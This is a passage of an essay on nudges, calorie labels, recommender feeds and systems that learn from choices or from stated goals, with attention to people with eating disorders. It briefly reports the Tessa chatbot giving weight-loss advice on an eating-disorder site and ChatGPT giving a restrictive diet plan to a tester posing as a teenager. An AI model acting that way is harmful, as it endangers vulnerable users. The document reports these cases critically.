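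*Welfare effects of nudges* (Thunström, 2019) measured both how people felt about calorie information and the price they put on it. 417 Americans imagined eating out with a friend and chose between shrimp pasta and meatballs. They knew that one dish had 500 kilocalories and the other 1,000, but not which was which. Everyone's preferred dish was the one with 1,000. Asked how calorie information would make them feel, 42 per cent said good, 37 per cent neutral and 21 per cent bad.

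Participants then made a series of choices, such as between a $12 meal with calorie information and a $12.50 meal without it. On average, they valued the information at 39 cents. About 40 per cent would have paid at least 30 cents to get it, and 22 per cent would have paid at least that much to avoid it. Those who placed a negative value on it most often said they did not want to think about calories when eating out.

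Thunström also asked how much more people would pay for their favourite dish than for the other one. Only some of them knew the calories when they answered.

| Self-control over eating | Calories unknown | Calories known |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $5.15 | $5.34 |
| Medium | $6.14 | $4.07 |
| High | $6.70 | $4.43 |

The information made the richer dish less attractive to people with medium or high self-control but not to those with low self-control, who were also more likely to feel bad about it. The label therefore did the least for people with low self-control, the group it was most meant to help. But these links were weak. Self-control explained less than 2 per cent of the variation in what people would pay, so a designer could not use it to predict who would be worse off. The prices were also hypothetical, and people usually state higher prices than they would pay.

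In *Strategic ignorance of health risk* (2020), Nordström, Thunström and colleagues served lunch to 201 adults in Copenhagen. They let 96 of them choose between an envelope that revealed which of two meals had more calories and one that held a blank sheet. Forty-six per cent chose the blank sheet, and they ate more on average than they would have if informed. In this experiment, low self-control did not explain who avoided the information. Nordström and colleagues think people stayed ignorant so that they could believe their favourite meal was probably the one with fewer calories.

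In Copenhagen, people with a choice of envelopes ate as many calories on average as those who received no information. Making labels optional spares people who would rather not know, but there it also removed the benefit. On Luick and colleagues' imitation delivery site, by contrast, labels with an on-off switch had the largest estimated effects. People there did not have to eat what they ordered, so they had less reason to avoid the information.

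### How a better average can include losses

The total value that Thunström's participants placed on the information was $152.85. That figure combines gains of $356.40 for people who wanted it with losses of $203.55 for people who did not. The same can happen when a nudge improves the average diet. Suppose a café adds calorie labels and four customers respond as follows, with invented figures:

| Customer | Change in kilocalories | Gain or loss | Reason |
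|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | −500 | +$1.70 | She wanted a lighter lunch and can now find one |
| Her sister | −500 | −$0.70 | She prefers the rich dish, but guilt would spoil it |
| A colleague | 0 | −$0.50 | He orders the rich dish anyway and enjoys it less |
| A neighbour | 0 | +$0.30 | She was curious |
| Average | −250 | +$0.20 | |

Average calories fall and the average customer gains, but two of the four customers are worse off. Marta and her sister change their diets in the same way, so sales records cannot show that Marta gained and her sister lost. The sister might later come to value the lighter lunches, which could turn her loss into a gain, so a price she states today cannot settle whether the label was good for her.

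### Does wanting to eat better mean wanting a nudge?

Thaler and Sunstein say that their nudges make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, argues that this claim covers far fewer people than its supporters suppose. The argument has five steps:

1. If people's own judgement is the standard, a planner may not replace it with an expert's.
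2. The standard might mean what people would choose if they made no errors. But that chooser is imaginary, as Infante and colleagues also objected. Sugden's Bill has eaten a high-fat diet for years and thinks he eats sensibly. He may be wrong about his heart, but he does not want anyone to change his lunch.
3. The standard might instead mean a goal that people hold even while they fail to act on it. Thaler's dinner guests kept eating cashew nuts and thanked him when he took the bowl away, so they did want the nudge.
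4. Many people who ignore dietary advice do not think they are failing. Jane, who is overweight and usually picks cake over fruit, might say that she values pleasure more than a very long life, or that experts keep changing their minds.
5. Even breaking a resolution need not be a failure in Jane's own eyes if, like Joe with his cream cake, she dislikes being rigid.

So neither a poor diet nor a wish to improve it shows that someone wants a nudge. The person must also regard the lapses as failures and welcome help with them. The fourth step is partly a conjecture about how common Jane's attitude is. Sugden leaves open whether nudging people like Jane is justified, but thinks its supporters should openly defend it as paternalism.

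Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, replies that many nudges serve goals people already have. In one example, Meredith wants to lose weight, and calorie labels help her find lighter dishes. Sunstein compares such a nudge to satellite navigation, which picks a route to the destination the user has chosen, and readily calls it paternalism about means. Sunstein also cites the approval surveys and a poll of about 200 people, 70 per cent of whom agreed that they had some self-control issue.

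In a rejoinder, Sugden accepts the case of Meredith but not the evidence from surveys. Sugden argues that people may approve of a nudge because they think it is good for others, and only put up with it themselves. The poll also asked about any problem of self-control, "large or small", and began by saying that many people have one, which is itself a nudge. Sugden prefers to count how many people use tools that restrain them. At a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, gamblers used a button that locks them out of their accounts about 3,000 times a week, which amounts to at most 6 per cent of users in a year. For food, the nearest such test is Sadoff and colleagues' grocery experiment, in which about half the customers accepted an offer of commitment at least once.

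Sunstein concedes that some cases are harder, such as Gretchen's. She enjoys rich meals in her cafeteria, but when her employer moves the salads to the front, she chooses and enjoys those instead. She would be content with either layout, so her contentment cannot show which one the cafeteria should use. This also limits what satisfaction ratings can show in the recipe experiments, where people were often equally pleased with the healthier list.

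Sunstein's reply works well for labels, which Meredith can use for her own purpose. It works less well for a rearranged menu, because students in Arad and Rubinstein's study often shared the aim but disliked the method. When Marta ticked "less saturated fat", she gave her app better evidence of her goal than any opinion poll could, but she did not say how the app should help. Unlike a government, which cannot ask every diner, the app can ask her whether she wants labels, a different order or neither.

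### Health intentions in Saudi food apps

For *Food choice determinants and perceptions of healthy eating and food safety*, Alruwaili and Alharbi (2026) surveyed 303 users of food-delivery apps in Saudi Arabia between February and April 2025. About 59 per cent said they actively looked for healthy options when ordering. When asked which kinds of food they preferred, 78.5 per cent included fast food, 41 per cent desserts and 31 per cent salads. So at least 37 per cent said they looked for healthy options and also included fast food among their preferences.

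Alruwaili and Alharbi call this a gap between intention and behaviour, but they had no order records, so both figures are self-reported. Users could tick several kinds of food, so someone who orders a burger on Fridays and salads the rest of the week could truthfully give both answers. The researchers acknowledge that some users may also have said they looked for healthy food because it sounds better. The sample came from social media and personal contacts, and 70 per cent were in their twenties.

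The other answers suggest obstacles besides weak self-control. Price influenced 83 per cent of users. On a scale from 1 to 5, users tended to agree that healthy choices were hard to find (3.78) and were neutral on average about paying more for healthy food (3.00). Most apps lacked nutrition information at the time, because Saudi Arabia had only begun to phase in calorie labels the previous November. For a user who wants a healthy meal but can find only expensive ones, cheaper options would help more than a nudge.

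The researchers recommend that apps promote healthy dishes through their algorithms, but none of their 14 attitude statements was about whether users would want that. Users did strongly support showing restaurants' hygiene ratings (4.56 out of 5), but they could use that information as they liked.

Self-reports are the only direct evidence of whether a label made someone feel guilty or a reordered menu felt manipulative. But they are poor evidence of what people eat, and a quick answer about healthy food may not reflect a person's considered goals. The Saudi survey could have measured those goals better by asking users to open their last ten orders and mark the ones they wished they had made differently. The app would have had little reason to hide burgers from a user who marked none of their burger orders.

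## Cases of backlash and harm

The people in those surveys judged nudges that researchers had described, but in October 2017 some iPhone users found an unrequested nudge in Google Maps. Its critics, like later critics of calorie labels on English menus, worried most about people with eating disorders. Wanting to eat less can be part of their illness, so a system can harm them by promoting a health goal, doing what they ask, or showing them more of what they watch.

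### Mini cupcakes on Google Maps

Google Maps showed people who looked up a short driving route how many calories they could burn by walking instead, according to Hannam (2017), in *Google Maps Drops Calorie-Counting Feature After Twitter Backlash*. On walking routes, the figure appeared in the step-by-step directions but not on the map. The app also converted the calories into mini cupcakes. Consumerist's *Google Pulls Calorie Counting Feature From Maps App After Backlash* (2017) quotes Google's explanation that the average person burns 90 calories by walking a mile and that a mini cupcake has around 110.

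Google described the display as a test, and only some iPhone users saw it. They had not opted in and, as VICE reported, could not turn it off. The display was live for at least three days, although Leskin says in *The Death of Google Cupcakes* that it lasted a single day. iDrop News' *Google Maps Kills Controversial ‘Cupcake Calorie Counter’ Amid Outcry* reproduces a user's complaint from Friday 13 October, and Google removed the display on the evening of Monday 16 October, citing "strong user feedback".

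Critics made three main complaints. First, the app showed calorie counts to people looking up directions, including those recovering from eating disorders, who often work hard to stop counting calories. Second, the figures were crude. Bodies burn energy at different rates, and Slate's *Google Maps Ditches Its Half-Baked Cupcake Counter* (2017) found mini cupcakes with anything from 47 to 200 calories, so the same mile could burn off almost two cupcakes or less than half of one. Third, many users felt that the app was shaming them for eating, and the journalist Taylor Lorenz thought the pink cupcakes were aimed at women. Better figures would have addressed only the second complaint, but an off switch would have partly addressed the other two.

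Citymapper, another navigation app, had long shown the calories burned on a walk and converted them into food, such as hot dogs, bags of crisps or pints of bitter. Leskin notes that it had no off switch either, yet it drew much less protest. Leskin suggests that Citymapper was less prominent, which is plausible, since even a small share of Google's users is a lot of people. But the apps differed in other ways, and two cases are too few to tell which differences mattered. Citymapper's users may have known about the counter when they chose the app, while Google added one to an app people already relied on. A changing list of snacks and beer may also look more like a joke than a pink cupcake does.

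The withdrawal is weak evidence of how most users felt, because Google published no figures on how many people saw the display, liked it or walked further because of it. In an invented example, a million people see it, 600,000 like it and 50,000 dislike it. If one in 100 of those who dislike it complain online and one in 10,000 of those who like it post praise, there will be 500 complaints and 60 compliments. Complaints will outnumber compliments by about eight to one, even though twelve times as many people like the display as dislike it. In Thunström's actual survey, twice as many people expected to feel good about calorie information on a meal as expected to feel bad. Google may still have been right to withdraw the display, because mild amusement for many people does not obviously outweigh a relapse for a few.

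### Calorie labels on English menus

England's rule affected far more people, and researchers have studied it in much more detail. *The Calorie Labelling (Out of Home Sector) (England) Regulations 2021* (2021) came into force on 6 April 2022. They require businesses with at least 250 employees to show the calories in the food they serve on menus, websites and apps, along with a statement that adults need around 2,000 kilocalories a day.

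Beat, the UK's leading eating-disorder charity, had campaigned against the rule. In Beat's *Eating disorder charity frustrated and disappointed about calorie labelling on menus*, the charity's chief executive accused Parliament of overlooking research on the risks. Beat also doubted that labels would achieve their aim. It had surveyed 1,118 people who had experienced an eating disorder or cared for someone with one. According to The Independent's *Adding calories to menus will harm those with eating disorders, charity warns*, 93 per cent expected a negative effect. People who answer a campaigning charity's survey may be more worried than others with the same illness.

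The rule lets a business provide a menu without calories if a customer asks, but not by default, according to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys. In practice, this helps few people. *Does menu calorie labelling cause or exacerbate eating disorders?* (Brealey, Evans and colleagues, 2024) cites an observational study in which only 12 per cent of 90 outlets had such a menu. Asking for one can also reveal an eating disorder to the waiter and everyone at the table. In a survey the charity Beat ran a year after the rule began, respondents said that asking was embarrassing and led to unwanted questions, The Independent reported. About seven in ten said they ate out less.

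A larger and more varied survey found less agreement. Trompeter, Nadarajah and colleagues (2026), in *Views of people with disordered eating*, surveyed 1,001 people who had experienced disordered eating. They recruited participants through social media, a research database and a paid survey panel, partly to avoid hearing only from people with strong views. Half opposed the rule and 27 per cent supported it. Sixty-two per cent said it had affected them negatively, and 19 per cent said it had affected them positively.

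The researchers then sorted participants by their pattern of answers. About half fell into negative groups, including a fifth of the sample who disliked the labels so much that they avoided places that had them. Roughly a quarter were neutral and a quarter positive. People who had received treatment for an eating disorder were more likely to be in the group that avoided labels. People who currently binged more than twice a week were more likely to be in the positive group. Some participants said the numbers reassured them and let them eat out with friends. Trompeter and colleagues caution that a person may also call a label helpful because it makes strict calorie control easier, and that this control could be a symptom of an eating disorder.

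One participant reacted in both ways. While ill with anorexia and not wanting to recover, this person liked the labels and ate only where menus had them. After deciding to recover, they felt compelled to order the dish with the fewest calories instead of the one they wanted, and began to choose places without labels. An app that recorded a request for calorie counts before that decision would have stored a sincere preference that partly served the illness. But the labels had also allowed this person to start eating out again, so refusing the request would have done some harm too.

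These studies record how people think labels affect them. Brealey and colleagues found only one study that measured symptoms before and after labels appeared. Its 299 participants were female students at a university with a newly labelled cafeteria, and their eating, anxiety and body satisfaction did not change significantly. The researchers grouped them by an eating-attitudes questionnaire, not by diagnosis, so the result may not apply to people who are ill.

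### Did the labels change what people ate?

The case for accepting some distress depends on how much the labels help everyone else. Kalbus, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in out-of-home food purchasing following the introduction of England’s calorie labelling regulations*, used purchase records from a panel of about 7,500 people in Britain. They compared purchases in England with purchases from smaller outlets in Scotland and Wales, where the rule did not apply. They excluded large chains there because many had introduced the labels across the UK. After the rule began, people in England bought an estimated 96 fewer kilocalories a week than expected, but the interval ran from 471 fewer to 280 more. The average before the rule was about 2,350 a week, so the change could be anything from a useful fall of 20 per cent to a rise of 12 per cent.

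*Evaluating the association between the introduction of mandatory calorie labelling and energy consumed* gives a more precise estimate, based on exit surveys of 6,578 customers at 330 outlets. Purchases after the rule contained 11 more kilocalories on average, with an interval from 27 fewer to 50 more, so a large reduction is unlikely. The interval includes the reduction of 11 kilocalories per meal that Kalbus and colleagues quote from the latest combined analysis of labelling studies, but a change of that size would have little effect on anyone's weight.

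The rule did leave people better informed. After it began, customers in the exit surveys underestimated the calories in their meal by about 61 calories less than before. *Assessing the impact of a mandatory calorie labelling policy in out-of-home food outlets in England* reports that the share of people who noticed nutrition information rose from 16 per cent in 2020 to 26 per cent in 2022, and the share who used it rose from 8 to 13.5 per cent, though part of the rise came before the rule. The government's stated aim, however, was to reduce obesity. If the aim were informed choice, a customer who knows the calorie count and orders the burger anyway would not count as a failure.

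Neither study of purchases settles whether restaurants cut calories from their recipes. Brealey and colleagues cite an analysis in which labelling was associated with 15 fewer kilocalories per dish. If most of the benefit comes from recipe changes, diners distressed by the numbers gain nothing extra from having to read them. Restaurants might feel similar pressure if the figures were public but shown only after a click, although nobody has tested this in England.

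### Tessa and calorie trackers

Advice can do harm even when people ask for it. Tessa was a chatbot on the website of the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity. Researchers had written it as a fixed course to help prevent eating disorders. In their randomised trial with 700 women at risk, those who used it became less worried about weight and shape than those on a waiting list. The company that ran the chatbot later added generative AI, which allowed Tessa to give answers the researchers had not written. In May 2023, the activist Sharon Maxwell reported that Tessa had answered questions about eating disorders with advice on losing weight. NEDA withdrew it within days.

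Some of that advice would have been ordinary on a general health site but was dangerous on one whose visitors had come for help with eating disorders. The trial had tested the scripted version, so it did not show whether the version that gave this advice was safe.

General-purpose chatbots have a harder task, since they cannot assume that a user is ill. In *Fake Friend* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, described tests in which researchers posed as 13-year-olds. When one posed as a girl who said she was unhappy with her appearance, ChatGPT gave her a dangerously restrictive eating plan. Such tests show that a failure is possible but not how often it happens to real users, and OpenAI has since released several newer models. Refusing all questions about weight would avoid this failure, but it would also turn away people whose doctors have told them to lose weight.

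Calorie-tracking apps hold users to a target they have often set themselves. Levinson, Fewell and Brosof (2017) asked 105 people with eating disorders about the tracker MyFitnessPal. About three quarters had used it, and 73 per cent of those users thought it had contributed at least somewhat to their illness. Their answers don't establish that the app contributed, because people who already restrict their food have a reason to download a calorie counter. Hahn and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned about 200 female students at low risk of an eating disorder to use the same app for a month or not, and found no increase in risk. Both results could be right if trackers have little effect on most people but worsen an existing eating disorder.

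### Dieting videos on TikTok

TikTok comes close to promoting no health goal and simply following what users do, which a designer might consider safer after seeing these cases. Its main feed is a stream of short videos that an algorithm selects to hold the user's attention. *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (Griffiths, Harris and colleagues, 2024) compared the feeds of 42 people with eating disorders, mostly anorexia, with those of 49 healthy controls. Over one month, the participants received 1.03 million videos, or about 11,000 each.

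According to figures quoted in *How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders*, the feeds of people with eating disorders contained 146 per cent more videos about appearance, 142 per cent more about exercise and 335 per cent more about dieting than those of controls. They also contained 4,343 per cent more videos that promoted eating disorders, or about 44 times as many, probably because the controls saw hardly any. The study included only 91 people, so it is smaller than the number of videos suggests.

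Some difference is unsurprising, because people tend to see more of what they like. But Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain (2026) write in their review, *TikTok and Eating Disorders*, that people with eating disorders were only slightly more likely to engage actively with dieting videos, yet much more likely to receive them. The reviewers suspect that the algorithm relies on passive signals such as watch time, which would be the same whether a person found a 20-second video distressing or enjoyable. Past searches or the accounts that people followed could also have shaped their feeds.

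The two groups spent about the same amount of time on TikTok, but those with eating disorders found it much harder to stop. As in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a company that looked only at time spent could not tell whether users were watching by choice or struggling to leave.

In *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’*, Parnell, Hunt and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 young people in Britain who had experienced disordered eating. Several described watching one video that they knew was bad for them and then getting many more. TikTok has a "not interested" button, but one participant felt that the app worked against her even when she tried to use the button. In Shirali's model, such a click makes it easier for users to steer the algorithm only if the algorithm gives it enough weight relative to the time they spend watching.

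Looking for help does not reliably improve the feed either. Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Blurring the Boundaries* that half of 250 videos labelled as being about recovery contained elements that favoured eating disorders, such as weight comparisons. Among 42 people with eating disorders whose feeds they examined, those who received more recovery videos also tended to receive more videos promoting the illness (a rank correlation of 0.91, or 0.81 after accounting for how much people watched). An algorithm that learns which subjects hold someone's attention can easily treat a wish to recover as an interest in being ill. However, the 31 adults interviewed for Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people with eating disorders* described both harm and support, so hiding the whole subject would also remove content that helps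 them.

None of this proves that the feeds made anyone more ill. In experiments, young women who watched videos about dieting or extreme thinness felt worse about their bodies soon afterwards. Kruger, Pruscino and colleagues (2026), in *Tick‐Tock, the Time Has Come*, reviewed 58 articles and judged the findings mixed. Most participants were young women. There is little evidence over longer periods. The review describes a nine-month study of 229 Belgian girls that found no effect of TikTok use on body image but was too small to rule one out. The feed study is still strong evidence against treating behaviour as a neutral guide, because it found the most dieting videos in the feeds of people with a medical reason to avoid them.

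### Testing the common explanations

Critics tend to blame these systems for giving advice that nobody requested, offering no way to avoid it, setting one goal for everyone and taking a moral tone. The combination differs from case to case.

| Case | Requested? | Way to avoid it | Goal | Moral tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Maps | No | None | Same for everyone | Strong, to its critics |
| Citymapper | No | None | Same for everyone | Playful |
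| English menus | No | A different menu, rarely available | Same for everyone | Plain numbers beside a daily guideline |
| Tessa | Yes, but for help with eating disorders | Leave the chat | Weight loss, for the wrong audience | Supportive |
| Calorie trackers | Yes | Delete the app | Often the user's own | Varies |
| TikTok | Users open the feed but don't pick the videos | Buttons that some users find weak | Attention, with a different feed for each user | Depends on the video |

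Moral tone probably explains some of the anger at Google, but plain calorie counts on English menus also make some diners feel guilty. Trompeter and colleagues' survey tests the effect of presentation better, because the same people ranked eight kinds of label. Standard calorie labels were among the three least popular for 53 per cent of participants, compared with 78 per cent for labels that state how much exercise would burn off a dish. Participants worried that these exercise labels would encourage the idea that people must earn their food. Google's cupcakes also linked exercise to food, so the way an app presents calories seems to matter as well as the number itself.

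Unrequested advice annoys people, but advice can also be harmful when people ask for it. Users chose to download calorie trackers and to talk to Tessa, an eating disorder chatbot. A request for advice is especially weak evidence of someone's considered goals when an eating disorder causes their wish to eat less.

Personalisation doesn't solve the problem either. Unlike Google's cupcake, which was the same for everyone, TikTok's feed is different for each user, and it may show a vulnerable person more dieting videos the more closely it follows their attention. Tailoring advice to Marta's wish to eat less saturated fat would help her only because she is well and her wish is sincere.

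The lack of an opt-out is the easiest feature for designers to fix. It cannot alone explain the protest against Google, since Citymapper had no off switch either. English diners who had an official opt-out still struggled, because using it meant asking in public for something that most outlets did not have. When Trompeter and colleagues offered the alternative of optional labels that diners could open with a phone, 64 per cent of participants put it among their top three. Luick and colleagues' trial suggests that offering this choice need not weaken the labels' effect on other customers, but optional labels would not protect someone who is ill and wants to see the numbers, as the participant with anorexia once did.

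## Experiments comparing systems built on choices with systems built on stated aims

Most of the food experiments judged success by a health score, so they cannot show whether an app that learns from Marta's clicks serves her better than one that learns from what she says she wants. Researchers have to build and compare both kinds of system to answer that, and they have done so mainly with news articles, social media posts, lotteries and chatbot answers. The results conflict, largely because the researchers used different standards of success.

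### Articles people would ideally read

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) first showed 898 people 52 social media posts about news articles. For each article, people rated from 0 to 100 how much they "actually" wanted to read it and how much they would "ideally" want to. They also said how likely they were to read it now and to save it for later. The researchers trained two models on these likelihood answers for 42 of the articles, one to predict a person's actual preferences among the other ten and one to predict their ideal preferences.

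In the main experiment, 6,488 new people answered the now-or-later questions about the 42 posts. The researchers then recommended to each person one of the ten remaining articles, picked by the actual-preference model, by the ideal-preference model or at random. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models would have picked different articles. For example, the ideal-preference model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the actual-preference model was more likely to recommend an article about a paternity scandal.

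People could accept the recommended article or take one picked at random from the ten. Everyone then read the recommended article regardless of their choice, so the later ratings were not limited to people who had wanted it.

| | Article picked for actual preference | Article picked for ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (seven-point scale) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
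| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

A company that compared the two models by clicks would have kept the one that left people feeling worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues described this danger in theory. But people also enjoyed the ideal articles less, and someone who thinks Joe's small pleasures matter would count that as a loss.

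Each person read only one article, which took about two minutes, so the results don't show how people would feel after following such recommendations for longer. Every outcome after the choice is a self-report, and nobody had to pay the stated price. The question about feeling better off is similar to the question about ideal reading, so a person who believes that sensible people read about pensions may answer both from that belief, whether or not the article was useful.

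Both models learned from answers to questions, so the "actual" model was not trained on clicks either. The actual model was also rather weak. In a check on the first group, its article beat the ideal model's by only about 4 points out of 100 on actual preference, while the ideal model's article won by 15 on ideal preference. Real platforms have far more data on what holds people's attention, so their recommendations might be more enjoyable and harder to resist. Khambatta and colleagues also chose the ten articles for how much conflict they produced, so the two models would probably differ less on an ordinary day's news.

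### Feeds ranked by what users say they want to see

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compares the posts selected by the engagement-driven algorithm of Twitter, now called X, with what users said they wanted to see. The researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown each user, and the researchers added the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. Users then saw all the posts in random order and said whether they wanted to see posts like each one.

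Twitter users rated the algorithm's posts only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent ones, and rated its political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower. Yet Twitter's experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. The posts it picked expressed more anger and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents.

The researchers then simulated a third feed from the ten posts each user most wanted to see, out of the twenty or so collected. It contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the algorithm's feed, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but almost entirely because it dropped posts from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed, so the simulated feed was more one-sided.

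When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of posts without political hostility, hostile posts became much rarer and the feed did not become more one-sided. This rule reflected the researchers' view of healthy debate, so it needs its own justification, as would adding a health score to Marta's stated preferences. The comparison is exploratory because nobody used the simulated feed. If users had been able to choose from more than twenty posts, they might have picked some civil ones from the other side.

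*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some kinds of behaviour fit people's stated values better than others. In the study, 715 American users of X answered questions about basic values such as caring and tradition, and a language model labelled the values that posts expressed. Posts from the accounts people followed tended to match their values (an average rank correlation of 0.30), but the correlation was slightly negative for the posts the algorithm promoted from among these (−0.15). Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, while replies did not, perhaps because people reply to argue. According to the code Twitter published in 2023, the algorithm gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

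The data on likes and replies came from only 149 people, so the explanation is tentative. If it holds, designers could match users' aims more closely, without asking about them, by giving more weight to deliberate acts. For example, a recipe site could give more weight to saving a recipe than to lingering on its photograph.

Surveying users does not help a recommender serve their goals if the questions are about something else. In January 2026, Meta described adding survey answers to the ranking of Facebook's short videos, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). Meta asks users how well a video matches their interests, and it reports that more users kept coming back. Marta could truthfully answer that a cheesecake video matched her interests perfectly, even if it did not serve her goals.

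People may also describe a feed they think is good in general. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026), 20 young Americans put together a news feed for an invented person and found it more satisfying and higher in quality than one built for engagement. The researchers had excluded people whose behaviour matched their statements. Participants also gave up nothing by choosing for someone else, which was Sugden's complaint about surveys that ask people to approve of nudges.

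### Thirteen choices against a written instruction

The best evidence for learning from choices comes from an experiment with lotteries. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), 267 Americans chose between two lotteries 13 times, for example between a guaranteed prize and a chance at a larger one. With those choices in view, they wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. Their bonus could depend on the agent's decisions, so they had a reason to write clearly. They then made 13 similar choices themselves.

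Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 correctly predicted 74 per cent of a person's later choices when given only their first 13 choices, 71 per cent when given only their written instructions, and 65 per cent when given no information about them. Two of the harder choices were enough for the model to predict as accurately as it did from the instructions.

The instructions did worse mainly because people left things out. They averaged 239 characters, or about two sentences. When Claude wrote instructions from the same 13 choices, an agent that followed them reached 73 per cent, which was not statistically different from the agent that saw the choices. The gap between choices and instructions was widest among people who broke the standard rules for choosing under risk. One such rule is that cutting the odds of both prizes by the same proportion should not change which lottery a person prefers. Someone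 who breaks it has tastes that are harder to put into words. People who never broke these rules showed no clear gap.

Results also varied a good deal around the average. Choices worked better for 46 per cent of people, instructions worked better for 28 per cent, and the two tied for the rest. People could not tell which worked better for them. Among those for whom it made a difference, 56 per cent picked the better agent, which could easily be chance. This is a problem for the proposal by Lyngs and colleagues that users should choose how a system infers their preferences. However, Marta might choose the method that supports her aim, even if the other predicts her better.

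The answer also depends on which AI model is used. Ellis and Huang gave the models both people's choices and their instructions. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67 per cent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49 per cent of the time. Two assistants with the same information could therefore recommend different lotteries to the same person.

### Later choices as the standard

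The lottery experiment, like the offline recipe tests, treated people's own choices as the correct answers. That is reasonable for lotteries, since few people are trying to stop preferring sure prizes, but less reasonable for desserts, which more people are trying to cut back on.

Suppose Marta eats cheesecake on nine of 13 evenings and yoghurt on the other four, then does the same over the next 13. One agent sees her first 13 desserts and predicts cheesecake every night. Another sees only her instruction, "I want to eat yoghurt", and predicts yoghurt every night. Each morning Marta also says which dessert she wishes she had eaten, and on ten mornings she says yoghurt.

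| Standard | Agent with her choices | Agent with her instruction |
|---|---|---|
| What she ate | 9 of 13 correct | 4 of 13 correct |
| What she wished she had eaten | 3 of 13 correct | 10 of 13 correct |

Under the first standard, an instruction scores poorly even though it may accurately describe a goal she is failing to reach. The grocery customers' advance orders would score poorly for the same reason. The result under the second standard depends on when she answers, just as Joe's regrets depended on timing. Ellis and Huang accept that a person's true preferences may be unclear in such cases, and give favouring the present as an example.

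Khambatta and colleagues, by contrast, asked people whether they felt better off, which gives an advantage to a model trained on what people ideally want. In both experiments, the system that performed better had learned from evidence similar to the test.

Clicks cannot reveal second-order preferences, but some other behaviour can. The grocery customers who gave up the option to exchange their food showed that they did not want to act on a later impulse. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophical paper, argues that no behavioural data can reveal such preferences, so a recommender that served them could hardly avoid asking users directly. That claim is too strong, because designers could also learn from actions like the grocery customers' if their apps let users take them.

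### General priorities and specific requests

Written instructions may also fail because they are too general. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated how important it was that an AI's answers be, for instance, factual, safe or creative. The same people then wrote prompts, received answers from up to four models at a time, and scored each answer from 1 to 100. Companies also use ratings like these to train AI assistants, so it matters whether the ratings reflect what people say they value.

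People's ratings only partly matched the qualities they said they valued. Those who put more weight on a quality did not, on average, give higher scores to answers with more of the text features meant to represent it. But some of those features were crude. The one for factual answers counted numbers and capitalised words, which cannot distinguish a true date from a false one. When the researchers instead used other participants' opinions of each model, people did favour models that others considered strong on the qualities they cared about. So some of the apparent gap between what people said and how they rated answers came from how the researchers measured the qualities.

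Length had a larger effect on ratings than any other feature the researchers measured, although the opening survey had not mentioned it. Among answers to the same prompt, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher. People's general priorities did not predict how much weight they gave length, but those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave it less weight in later ones. Likewise, Marta would help an app more by asking for "less saturated fat" than for "healthy" food, and more still by asking for "nothing over 5 g per 100 g".

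Even specific requests barely improved predictions. A model that treated everyone alike put 65.8 per cent of pairs of answers in the right order, and adding the most useful personal information raised this by 0.13 percentage points. Using a better model without any personal information raised it by 1.11 points. People differed consistently in how much they rewarded length, but most had held only about six conversations, too few to estimate one person's tastes.

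Asking about a single item can work much better. *You Know What You Will Like*, by the same researchers (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), studied members of the film site MovieLens who had guessed how they would rate films they had not seen. In 551 cases, the member rated the film at least a day after guessing. The guesses correlated with these later ratings at 0.69, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for algorithms the researchers trained on up to 33 million ratings. Members may know things that no rating history contains, such as that a trailer was dull or that a trusted friend loved the film. A recipe app could similarly ask Marta how much she expects to like a particular lentil curry, rather than whether she likes lentils.

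However, people mostly ignore such questions. Members left 98.8 per cent of the prompts unanswered, and the test covers only films they went on to rate. A rating also measures enjoyment more than endorsement. For example, Marta could correctly predict that she would give the cheesecake five stars and still want the app to stop offering it.

### Preferences formed in conversation

None of these experiments asked people to think for long. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, came closer, by having people talk with a language model before it judged anything for them. In the first of two studies, 21 people watched a computer-controlled figure pick apples near orchards that belonged to others, and decided whether it was behaving respectfully. The conversation had four stages:

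1. The person judged a few contrasting examples and explained each judgement.
2. The model guessed which features the person was relying on and suggested others to consider.
3. The person accepted or rejected these suggestions and could revise the earlier judgements.
4. The model asked about the new example it was least sure of.

A language model then used the whole conversation to judge new examples. It agreed with the person's later judgements 68 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for a version that had examples and explanations but no conversation. These figures give equal weight to respectful and disrespectful cases. In the second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident, and the corresponding figures were 65 and 53 per cent.

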